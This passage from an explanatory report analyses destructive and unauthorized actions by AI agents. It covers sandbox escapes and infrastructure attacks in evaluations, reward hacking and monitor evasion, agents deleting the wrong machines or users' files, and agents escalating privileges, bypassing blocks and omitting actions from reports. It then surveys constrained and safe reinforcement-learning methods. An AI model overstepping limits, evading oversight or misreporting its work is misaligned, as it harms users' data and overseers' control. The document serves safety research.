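Many of the tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. These evaluation tasks resemble the earlier training example, in which every careful attempt fails and only a destructive one passes.

Difficulty may not have been the only factor. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, and a hard task keeps an agent working for longer. The 93 per cent figure shows where the trouble was concentrated, but it doesn't separate the effect of having no honest solution from the effect of having more time to look for a dishonest one.

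After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of production ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the setting, and the July figures don't measure the risk to an ordinary user.

When many agents run, some may still attack infrastructure even if the rate of attacks falls a hundredfold. If 5 per cent of agents attacked under research settings and 0.05 per cent under production settings, a run of 20,000 agents would include about ten attackers under production settings instead of a thousand. Even ten could still matter, since a single agent in July started the message board that 1,200 agents went on to use.

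OpenAI has since made automated monitoring of models' written reasoning mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Staff are called at any hour for the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI also redesigned its sandboxes and is expanding rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken.

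OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate by running the monitors on an incident whose details it already knew. The rule about pausing may matter at least as much as better detection, because on 27 June an alarm reached the right people and they let the evaluation continue.

### Anthropic's incidents and a test of their cause

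OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in another organisation's environment, without their usual safeguards. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

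A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during its own testing. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tentatively attributes the behavior to recklessness and motivated reasoning. The models were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a narrow exercise. Models that had been told everything was simulated may also have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let them carry on. Anthropic also blames the set-up, because a false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to doubt that what they saw was real. One fictional target shared its name with a real website.

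Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed. To test this, its researchers trained an Opus-class Claude model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. They then put the model into simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the incidents at OpenAI and the UK institute. Another language model generated fake results for every command, so nothing real was at risk.

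The model trained on these environments tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

This is stronger evidence about cause than the incident reports, because the researchers changed the training and compared the model before and after. It shows that rewarded cheating can make a model willing to attack infrastructure, but not how much of the behaviour in July came from such cheating, since ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed environments. Anthropic says that cheating in training isn't the only cause.

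In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

In February, during training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic caught early that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and that it was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days before, changed the environments and resumed training. Restoring a checkpoint can remove habits like these, but it can't reverse anything the agent did outside its sandbox after the checkpoint was saved.

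After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for evaluations that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a human. It built a similar monitor for reinforcement learning, but modified it to avoid the problem with interruptions described earlier, so that the model would have no incentive to evade the monitor.

### Harm without a reward for it

All these explanations trace harm to something that training rewarded. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Missing Half* whether a model would do damage during training when the reward was unrelated to the damage.

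The researchers trained eight small open models on ordinary programming problems. A program ran the model's code and based the reward on whether it passed a set of tests. The researchers changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each problem. One prompt explained that the model was in training, that a colleague's career would suffer if another team's new model was deployed, and where the new model's file was located. In the paper's illustration, the model solved the problem and slipped in a command that deleted the file.

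The team wrote 108 such prompts, 36 at each of three levels. Prompts at the first level told the model to do the harmful thing, those at the second only hinted at it, and those at the third gave background information without suggesting any action. The prompts drew equally on three motives: the model's own interests, conflicts with others' goals, and social pressure. The possible harms included tampering with results, deleting saved models, filling the disk, using up memory and sending private data elsewhere.

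A prompt scored 1 if at least one harmful act occurred during the training run and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores, as percentages, over ten types of harm. The models marked "reasoning" work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Model | Told to do harm | Given a hint | Given background only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
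| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.2 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B (reasoning) | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 74.4 per cent comes from one model, and no other scored above 30 per cent on background information alone. For both Qwen3 models tested with and without reasoning, the reasoning version did much less harm. That comparison is less certain because the high cost of training limited each reasoning model to one run per prompt, while the others had three.

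Filling the disk was among the most common harms. Given only background information, six of the eight models filled the disk under at least two of the three relevant prompts. Only three corrupted or deleted saved models when given the same information, and none did so in more than a third of its runs. These differences are rough because each type of harm was tested with only three or four prompts.

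The scoring method also makes rare acts look common. If a model wrote harmful code in only 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, a training run of 5,000 rollouts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of scoring 1. This measure is sensible for irreversible acts, because a single deletion is enough to lose a file. But the score is the same whether the model did harm once or constantly by the end of training, so it can't show whether training reinforced the behaviour.

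Zhang and colleagues report that the model also caused harm when it had to find the background information in files, and when an earlier stage of training had taught it the information. The researchers invented all this background to create a motive, and few real system prompts would describe a rival's file and a colleague's fears. The experiments show that a model can enter training with a reason to do damage, so fixing the reward wouldn't remove every cause of harm.

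### Accidents, habits and mistakes in these cases

ROME's acts occurred during training, so they were not mistakes by a finished model. The mining was more likely an accident than a tactic for raising a test score, since it could not plausibly have raised one. The remote connection could have been either.

The first stray file and the first note on OpenAI's package service also look like accidents of exploration. The probing that followed is the best-supported example of a reinforced habit in real training, because it earned reward in known rollouts and became more frequent.

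The agents' weights weren't being updated during the July evaluations, so the breach of Hugging Face wasn't an exploratory accident in the sense used here. It wasn't simply a mistake either, because although the agents were wrong about the grader, many of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside the task and went ahead. A habit of probing and cheating from training explains more of what they did, and the setting strongly influenced whether that habit appeared. The outage was closer to a mistake, because it was an unintended result of the same habit.

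The case for calling the behaviour partly a mistake is strongest for the Claude incidents of 30 July, because the models had false information about where they were. One of the checks suggested earlier would test this by giving the model the correct information and seeing whether it stops. Anthropic has begun rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment. The UK institute's case is harder to excuse as a mistake, because the internet access there was deliberate. The harmful behaviour of the model trained on 80 flawed environments is a habit that its training was designed to reinforce.

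The models in "The Missing Half" caused damage during training, but they were responding to a story in the prompt, and the damage earned them no extra reward. Such an act is at first more like an accident than a habit, though it could become a habit if it happened to occur in rollouts that passed the tests.

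## Destructive actions by finished agents, and how they are measured

An agent can still explore after training ends and its weights stop changing. Suppose a company deploys the coding agent and asks it to free space on the shared server. The agent tries to delete its old build files and gets a "permission denied" error. It can stop and ask, or it can retry with administrator rights or try deleting another folder or somebody else's cache. It can't be sure what any of these alternatives will do until it tries them, so trying one is exploration within a single task.

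### Exploring without learning

As in training, the server runs a deployed agent's commands before anyone has judged them, and the risk builds with every alternative the agent tries. Unlike in training, an accident doesn't make the same command less likely in future sessions. The model can use an error message for the rest of the session, because the message stays in the text it reads, but the next session starts with the same probabilities as before unless developers change the model or the software around it. While training usually takes place in a sandbox, a deployed agent may be working on the only copy of someone's data.

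Training may still explain why the agent keeps trying. If the agent passed training tasks more often when it persisted after an error than when it gave up, training would have reinforced persistence, and the finished model would persist even in tasks where stopping is the better choice.

Agents sometimes damage their own tools. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts and could run commands. One agent had agreed to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. The secret was in an email, and the agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client. The email was still on the provider's server, so the agent had lost a tool it needed for other work without removing the secret. This looks more like poor judgement than a tactic that any sensible reward would favour.

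### Meltdowns after ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after harmless everyday errors, such as a missing file, when nobody is attacking them. They define an *accidental meltdown* as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error.

The agents ran in a container that intercepts requests to the file system and the network and can return a false error. The tasks were simple, such as summarizing a file or fetching one from a website. Four of the errors were local: a missing file, a missing software package, a file the agent lacked permission to read, and a protected file that required administrator rights. The other three came from the web: a page that didn't exist, a page that lacked the requested details, and a page that blocked the agent for sending too many requests. Each task also ran without the error for comparison.

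The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in five *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. GPT-5 had the most runs, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 appeared only in a small pilot. A language model labelled each run using a taxonomy that the researchers built from GPT-5's behaviour and checked by hand.

| Type of meltdown | Examples |
|---|---|
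| Scope overreach | Searching unrelated files, guessing web addresses, scraping a person's other pages |
| Misleading reporting | Claiming a result the agent didn't obtain |
| Unauthorized outreach | Emailing a website's owner without being asked |
| Boundary subversion | Gaining administrator rights, changing access controls, weakening the security of a connection |
| Unauthorized access and disclosure | Reading protected files, revealing private content |

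Agents encountered an error in 2,000 rollouts, and 1,297 of these (64.9 per cent) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents left 49 per cent of these behaviours out of their final reports to users, including 41 per cent of the behaviours that succeeded.

The labels were fairly reliable. Human experts agreed with the labelling model on 96.5 per cent of 260 sampled behaviours. In 406 successful rollouts without errors, the model flagged only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Labels from a second model, made by Google, matched the first model's 82 per cent of the time on whether a rollout contained a meltdown.

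The 64.9 per cent figure measures how often agents overreach and is weak evidence of how often they destroy things. The full taxonomy has 13 behaviours, and deleting data is not one of them. The figure also depends on the mix of errors. More than half of GPT-5's error runs used the missing web page, which led to a lot of searching. A missing software package led to only 6 medium- or high-severity behaviours in 72 GPT-5 runs, and a page with missing details led to only 4.

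The harness, the software surrounding the model, also mattered a lot. An agent that was denied permission to a file could still run administrator commands in the container without a password. GPT-5 escalated its privileges 14 times in 18 runs in the Magentic-One harness, but only once in 18 runs in each of two other harnesses.

### Does exploration cause the harm?

To study exploration, Jha and colleagues counted the steps in each rollout and divided that number by the average for error-free rollouts with the same harness and task. Errors made rollouts two to three times as long. Rollouts with a meltdown were longer, on average, than rollouts that had an error but stayed safe.

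Part of this link comes from the length of the runs. Some of the behaviours, such as guessing web addresses, consist of extra steps, and a longer run gives any bad behaviour more chances to appear. But length can't explain all of it. The runs with errors had 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 0.41 per 1,000 in the successful runs without errors. Harm was about 160 times as frequent per step, so the errors must have changed what the agents did as well as how long they worked.

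In a trial run while preparing the study, the researchers asked a GPT-5.2 agent to get a text file from a researcher's website, but the file wasn't there. The agent guessed other addresses on the site, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known safety benchmark that included requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account running the agent, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

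In the pilot with Opus 4.8, an agent in Claude Code correctly concluded that something was blocking its access to a web address, noted this in its project memory and stopped. The harness was set to prompt the agent until it reached a goal, so it prompted the agent to continue. The agent then got around the block and saved working instructions for doing so in its memory, where later agents could read them. The file it wanted had never existed. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. A finished agent normally starts each session afresh, but memory of this kind can carry a workaround into later sessions without any change to the weights.

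More capable models also had these problems. Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, including searching outside the task and getting around blocks on remote access. Giving GPT-5 more room to reason didn't reduce meltdowns. The evidence on capability is weaker than the evidence for the main result because the team ran fewer tests on the other models. The trend also reverses in later models on some measures (see the GPT-6 Astra figures below).

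### The wrong virtual machines

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, did destroy something while exploring after a failed step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a summary from the company's internal monitoring of a case where a user authorized the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

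OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish and to a loose reading of instructions that treats any action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. The company found that GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5, and suspects this is partly because the newer model is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. System prompts that stress persistence can strengthen the effect.

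A local reward could produce this pattern. If a grader checks only that three machines are gone, deleting the wrong ones scores as well as deleting the right ones. But nothing published about the case shows that training contained such a task. The agent could instead have wrongly guessed that the machines had been renumbered. Rerunning the session with a note that machines 5, 6 and 7 belong to someone else would help separate these explanations.

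### The deleted home directories

In the same month, two developers complained publicly that GPT-5.6 had irreversibly deleted their files. OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. They occurred when users had turned on Full Access Mode and ran the model without a sandbox. The agent tried to point `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory. It then accidentally wiped the real home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake.

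This could happen, for example, if the agent sets the variable in one command and cleans up in another. If the second command runs in a fresh shell, the variable is back to its usual value, and a command meant to delete the temporary directory deletes everything in the user's home directory.

The explanation is plausible because the deletion doesn't help with the task and probably makes it harder, since the home directory often holds the project and the settings of the agent's tools. A habit of deleting home directories would therefore be hard to reinforce in any training task where those files mattered.

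But training could have reinforced the carelessness behind the mistake. In a disposable sandbox, wiping the home directory at the end of a task may carry no penalty, while printing the path before deleting it takes an extra step. If rollouts pass with or without this check, the update doesn't favour the careful ones, and a time limit or a discount on later rewards would favour the careless ones. If the agent verified paths before deletion less and less often at successive checkpoints, that would suggest training had reinforced carelessness, even though each deletion was still unintended.

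Some other destructive acts are harder to call mistakes. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5 during reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, the results indicated that the model was aware that the actions were transgressive. That finding concerns another company's model and doesn't show what happened in the home-directory cases. But it means developers can't assume an agent didn't know its actions were transgressive just because it was trying to help.

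### Tests on simulated systems

Developers want to find destructive behavior before users lose files, but they can't safely test for it on a real production system. Anthropic therefore tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, on text simulations of production systems, in which another language model made up the result of each command. Mythos Preview joined a task partway through, under time pressure and with no human to consult, and the task was difficult to finish without side effects.

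The test counts two kinds of failure. A destructive response disrupts other users or services, and an ineffective one gives up before looking properly for a safe solution. Ineffective responses count as failures because a model could avoid destroying anything by doing nothing. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3 per cent of trials and ineffective in another 0.5 per cent, the best result of any Claude model up to then.

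OpenAI has a similar test in which the model must complete a coding task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. When OpenAI also required a correct solution, both models scored 0.44. The environments are deliberately adversarial, so these scores don't measure how often users lose work in ordinary use.

For newer models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and project-management tools. The tests use ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources to induce errors. The table shows how often each outcome occurred with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when the model must ask the user before acting. Users get the policy by default.

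| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy alone reduced Sol's destructive actions to zero, so Sol's failure to ask first was a large part of the problem. The policy did not reduce Sol's service disruptions, perhaps because a model that doesn't foresee a disruption has no reason to ask about it.

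Every task in these workplaces had a safe route to completion. OpenAI tested blocked routes separately, starting each rollout just after the model hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of rollouts and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of the barriers were low-stakes. In another test, on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the model could obtain a flag by attacking a service outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of rollouts and Astra in none, even though Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI built the barrier test after Astra had finished training, and says it didn't construct training environments to target the ExploitGym test.

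Astra did worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave it difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Its actions included attacking simulated open-source projects, for example by contributing malicious code under a false identity. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent). When they prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The zero in OpenAI's test therefore can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of infrastructure, or even for other cybersecurity tasks.

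### Replaying real work

Invented scenarios may not resemble what users ask for. Anthropic's second test of Mythos Preview used transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forced changes to a code repository without permission. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive act, had a model choose the next action again, and had another model judge that choice.

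Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's transcripts the researchers used. Transcripts of one model's failures overrepresent the situations in which that model tends to fail, so Anthropic used failures by both models to limit the bias. Even when restarted from points where a model had acted destructively before, both models did so less than half the time. The original destructive actions were therefore partly due to chance in sampling, and a single rerun without one doesn't prove that a model has been fixed.

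That test can compare models but can't estimate how often ordinary work goes wrong, because every transcript in it ends at a known danger point. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* starts from ordinary internal coding tasks. It keeps the conversation fixed up to the last turn and has each model produce a new final turn. A tool simulator with access to a reconstruction of the workspace returns the results of the model's commands. A monitor then grades the turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

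On 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 73 flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135 per cent) and 34 for GPT-6 Astra (0.063 per cent). Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

These rates cover much more than destruction. The examples OpenAI published for Astra involve taking a service's credentials, weakening a deployment safeguard, bypassing access controls and granting an automated helper too many permissions. None of these examples is a deletion. The monitor also relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so missed cases could explain some of the fall. The monitor is less likely to miss deletions, because they usually show up in the commands themselves.

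### Small rates and heavy use

At a rate of 0.063 per cent, one user would rarely see a severe flag. But if a company's engineers gave Astra 20,000 such tasks a day, the simulation would predict about 13 severe flags a day, compared with about 27 for Sol.

The number of incidents can rise even when the failure rate falls. If a new model has half the failure rate of the old one but people give it three times as much work, incidents rise by 50 per cent. Anthropic measured a lower rate of reckless tool use in Mythos Preview than in earlier models but saw more incidents. It attributes the increase mainly to the model's wider use and partly to worse behaviour in early versions.

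The rate of destructive actions also depends on whether it is measured per response or per task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long coding task may contain hundreds. If such events were spread evenly, a task of 200 completions could have up to a 2 per cent chance of including one. They probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would make the share of affected tasks smaller.

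A score of zero does not rule out harm. A model that did nothing destructive in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true rate of about 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would complete 1,000 trials without a destructive action about 5 per cent of the time.

### Models that suspect a test

These figures reflect real use only if a model behaves the same way in a test. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

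The problem is worse in more artificial tests. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at maximum reasoning effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43 per cent of the transcripts in an automated audit scored high on a measure of whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can say how far to adjust a measured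 rate of destructive actions, or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation might do more damage than usual because it thinks nothing is real, although most discussion assumes that it will behave better. The UK institute raises this possibility about its own results, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly judged to be fake, the test would overstate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope, so a model that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation could still do real harm.

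## Limiting expected harm during learning

Designers can allow an act such as clearing a cache but count how often the agent does it and train the agent to keep that number below a limit. Robotics researchers developed most of the methods for this, and others have applied some of them to language models since at least 2023.

### A limit and a multiplier

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost functions to the standard model of reinforcement learning and gives each cost its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the limit:

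$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost over an episode, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. For the coding agent, let each deletion of the shared cache cost 1 and let $d$ be 0.1.

The commonest way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into a penalty that training adjusts. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

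$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of a unit of cost and can't fall below zero. Training changes the policy to raise $L$, while a second rule changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast.

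Suppose deleting the cache always gets the tests to pass, while careful attempts pass 40 per cent of the time. Deletion then adds 0.6 to the expected reward, so the agent gains from it as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.6. The agent starts by deleting the cache in 10 per cent of rollouts. After each round, $\lambda$ changes by half the difference between the deletion rate and 0.1. The deletion rate then changes by half of $0.6 - \lambda$, a simple stand-in for a real policy update.

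| Round | Deletion rate | New multiplier | Net gain from deleting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.41 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 1.18 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 1.21 | −0.61 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.16 | −0.56 |

With 1,000 rollouts per round, the agent deletes the cache about 3,100 times in eight rounds, although the limit allowed only 800. After round 8, with no deletions, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per round. At about round 20 it drops below 0.6, and the reward gained by deleting the cache again exceeds the penalty.

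Smaller steps would reduce these swings, but the swings also occur in practice. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) lists instability and sensitivity to settings among the known problems of training language models this way. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method is guaranteed to respect the limit only once training has converged.

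If training settles in this example, it does so at a multiplier of 0.6 and a deletion rate of 10 per cent. The best policy deletes as often as the limit allows, because every deletion adds to the reward. It deletes in some episodes and not in others. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a policy may have to mix actions at random like this to meet a limit exactly.

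### What an average allows

A limit of 0.1 expected deletions per episode allows 100,000 deletions in a million episodes. It also doesn't account for how the harm is distributed. An agent that deletes one cache in every tenth episode has the same expected harm as one that deletes a hundred caches in every thousandth episode.

Lowering the limit makes violations harder to measure. Suppose designers allow one deletion per million episodes and check batches of 1,000 episodes. An agent that deletes at ten times that rate would still show no deletions in 99 per cent of batches, so the multiplier would rarely rise. With a limit of zero, the multiplier never falls, but it still rises only after the agent has deleted something.

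Designers can set stricter limits. A limit on *probability* might allow deletions in at most 1 per cent of episodes. A hundred deletions can then no longer be offset by averaging over many episodes, but the limit still permits 10,000 bad episodes in a million. A limit at *every step* permits no deletions, and enforcing it usually requires a component that blocks the command before it runs.

The limit may need to hold during training as well as afterwards, depending on where the agent learns. An agent trained in a disposable simulator can break the limit thousands of times, as long as the finished policy respects it. On a live server, every deletion during training counts too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee zero violations during learning, and that physical systems often need further safeguards both during and after learning.

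### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training. At each update, CPO searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions. The policy's estimated cost must be within the limit, and its action probabilities must stay close to those of the current policy, within a *trust region*. CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update, which avoids the delay of adjusting one gradually. If the current policy is too far over the limit for a small change to fix, CPO uses the update only to reduce the cost, whatever the effect on reward.

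CPO needs a cost function, a limit and a starting policy that already respects the limit. In return, the theory bounds how far one update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_C$ is the most that letting the new policy choose a single action could change the expected cost in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = \epsilon_C = 0.01$, the bound allows an expected cost of 14 above the limit, so it doesn't protect a coding agent with a limit of 0.1. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations and on costs estimated from samples.

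CPO did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit in every task. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end but often exceeded it during training. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and its costs then rose faster than the multiplier could. A fixed penalty did even worse. With a penalty of 1, the same robot incurred enormous costs, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

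A later benchmark, Safety Gym, reversed the ranking. Ray and colleagues released it in 2019 as a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and safety costs. Although CPO has the better theory, Lagrangian methods enforced the limits there more consistently, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The survey adds that neither method guarantees the safety of a single episode, and that errors in approximation or sampling can push even the average cost over the limit.

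### Safety critics and recovery policies

Lagrangian methods and CPO change the policy after counting its violations. A *safety critic* tries to predict a violation before the agent acts. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a neural network to estimate

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state already violates the safety rule and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The result is the discounted probability of a violation now or later. When the agent's ordinary policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, a second policy takes over. This *recovery policy* has learned only to reduce the risk. Lipton and colleagues' fear network made similar predictions, but used them to lower the agent's reward and left its choice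 of action alone.

The critic needs examples of violations before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied recorded ones, such as a robot steered straight at the nearest obstacle. For a task that involved pulling a block out from among others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good results. The method did much worse without these examples. For the coding agent, engineers could create examples by staging cache losses on a disposable copy of the server.

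Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of completed tasks to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method across six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as high on a real surgical robot avoiding obstacles. These are large improvements, but the method has no formal guarantee and violations still happened. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when they did, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it. Recovery might be easier for the coding agent, since refusing to run a delete command leaves the cache intact, whereas a moving robot may hit something even if it stops trying to move.

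When the recovery policy in Recovery RL takes over, the ordinary policy trains as if its own proposed action had caused the result. Without this relabelling, the robots rarely completed a task. But it also teaches the ordinary policy which proposals trigger an intervention, and Leike and colleagues had to do the opposite to make their agent indifferent to interruptions. Thananjeyan's robots could avoid intervention only by choosing actions that the critic rated as safe. If the critic were a process on the coding agent's server, the agent might also learn to stop it.

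Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for recorded accidents. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that Recovery RL depends heavily on data collected under human supervision. They train an adversary to cause as many safety violations as it can, then train a safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible. This replaces recorded accidents with deliberate ones, so the adversary must be trained where accidents do no harm. The agent can also get stuck when its ordinary policy keeps moving it toward a danger and the safety policy keeps moving it away.

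In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent collide with a moving obstacle in a small practice grid and trained a classifier to recognize the situations that led to collisions. In new grids, the agent switched to a handwritten policy of waiting or stepping aside whenever the classifier detected danger, and it had far fewer collisions. But the classifier was right only 92 per cent of the time, even in this tiny world, and its errors would matter more where a single collision could do permanent damage.

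### Growing a set of safe actions

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from settings already known to be safe and tries new ones only when its data imply that they are safe too. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting from tests of similar ones. The model also gives an error range, which is narrow near past tests and wider further away.

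Suppose the coding agent wants to know how much of the cache it can clear without slowing other people's jobs by more than 10 per cent. The designers know that clearing 5 gigabytes is safe and that each further gigabyte adds at most 1 percentage point to the slowdown. If the agent tests 5 gigabytes and finds a slowdown of at most 3 per cent, it can safely test anything up to 12 gigabytes. If a test at 12 then shows a slowdown of at most 6 per cent, the safe range grows to 16.

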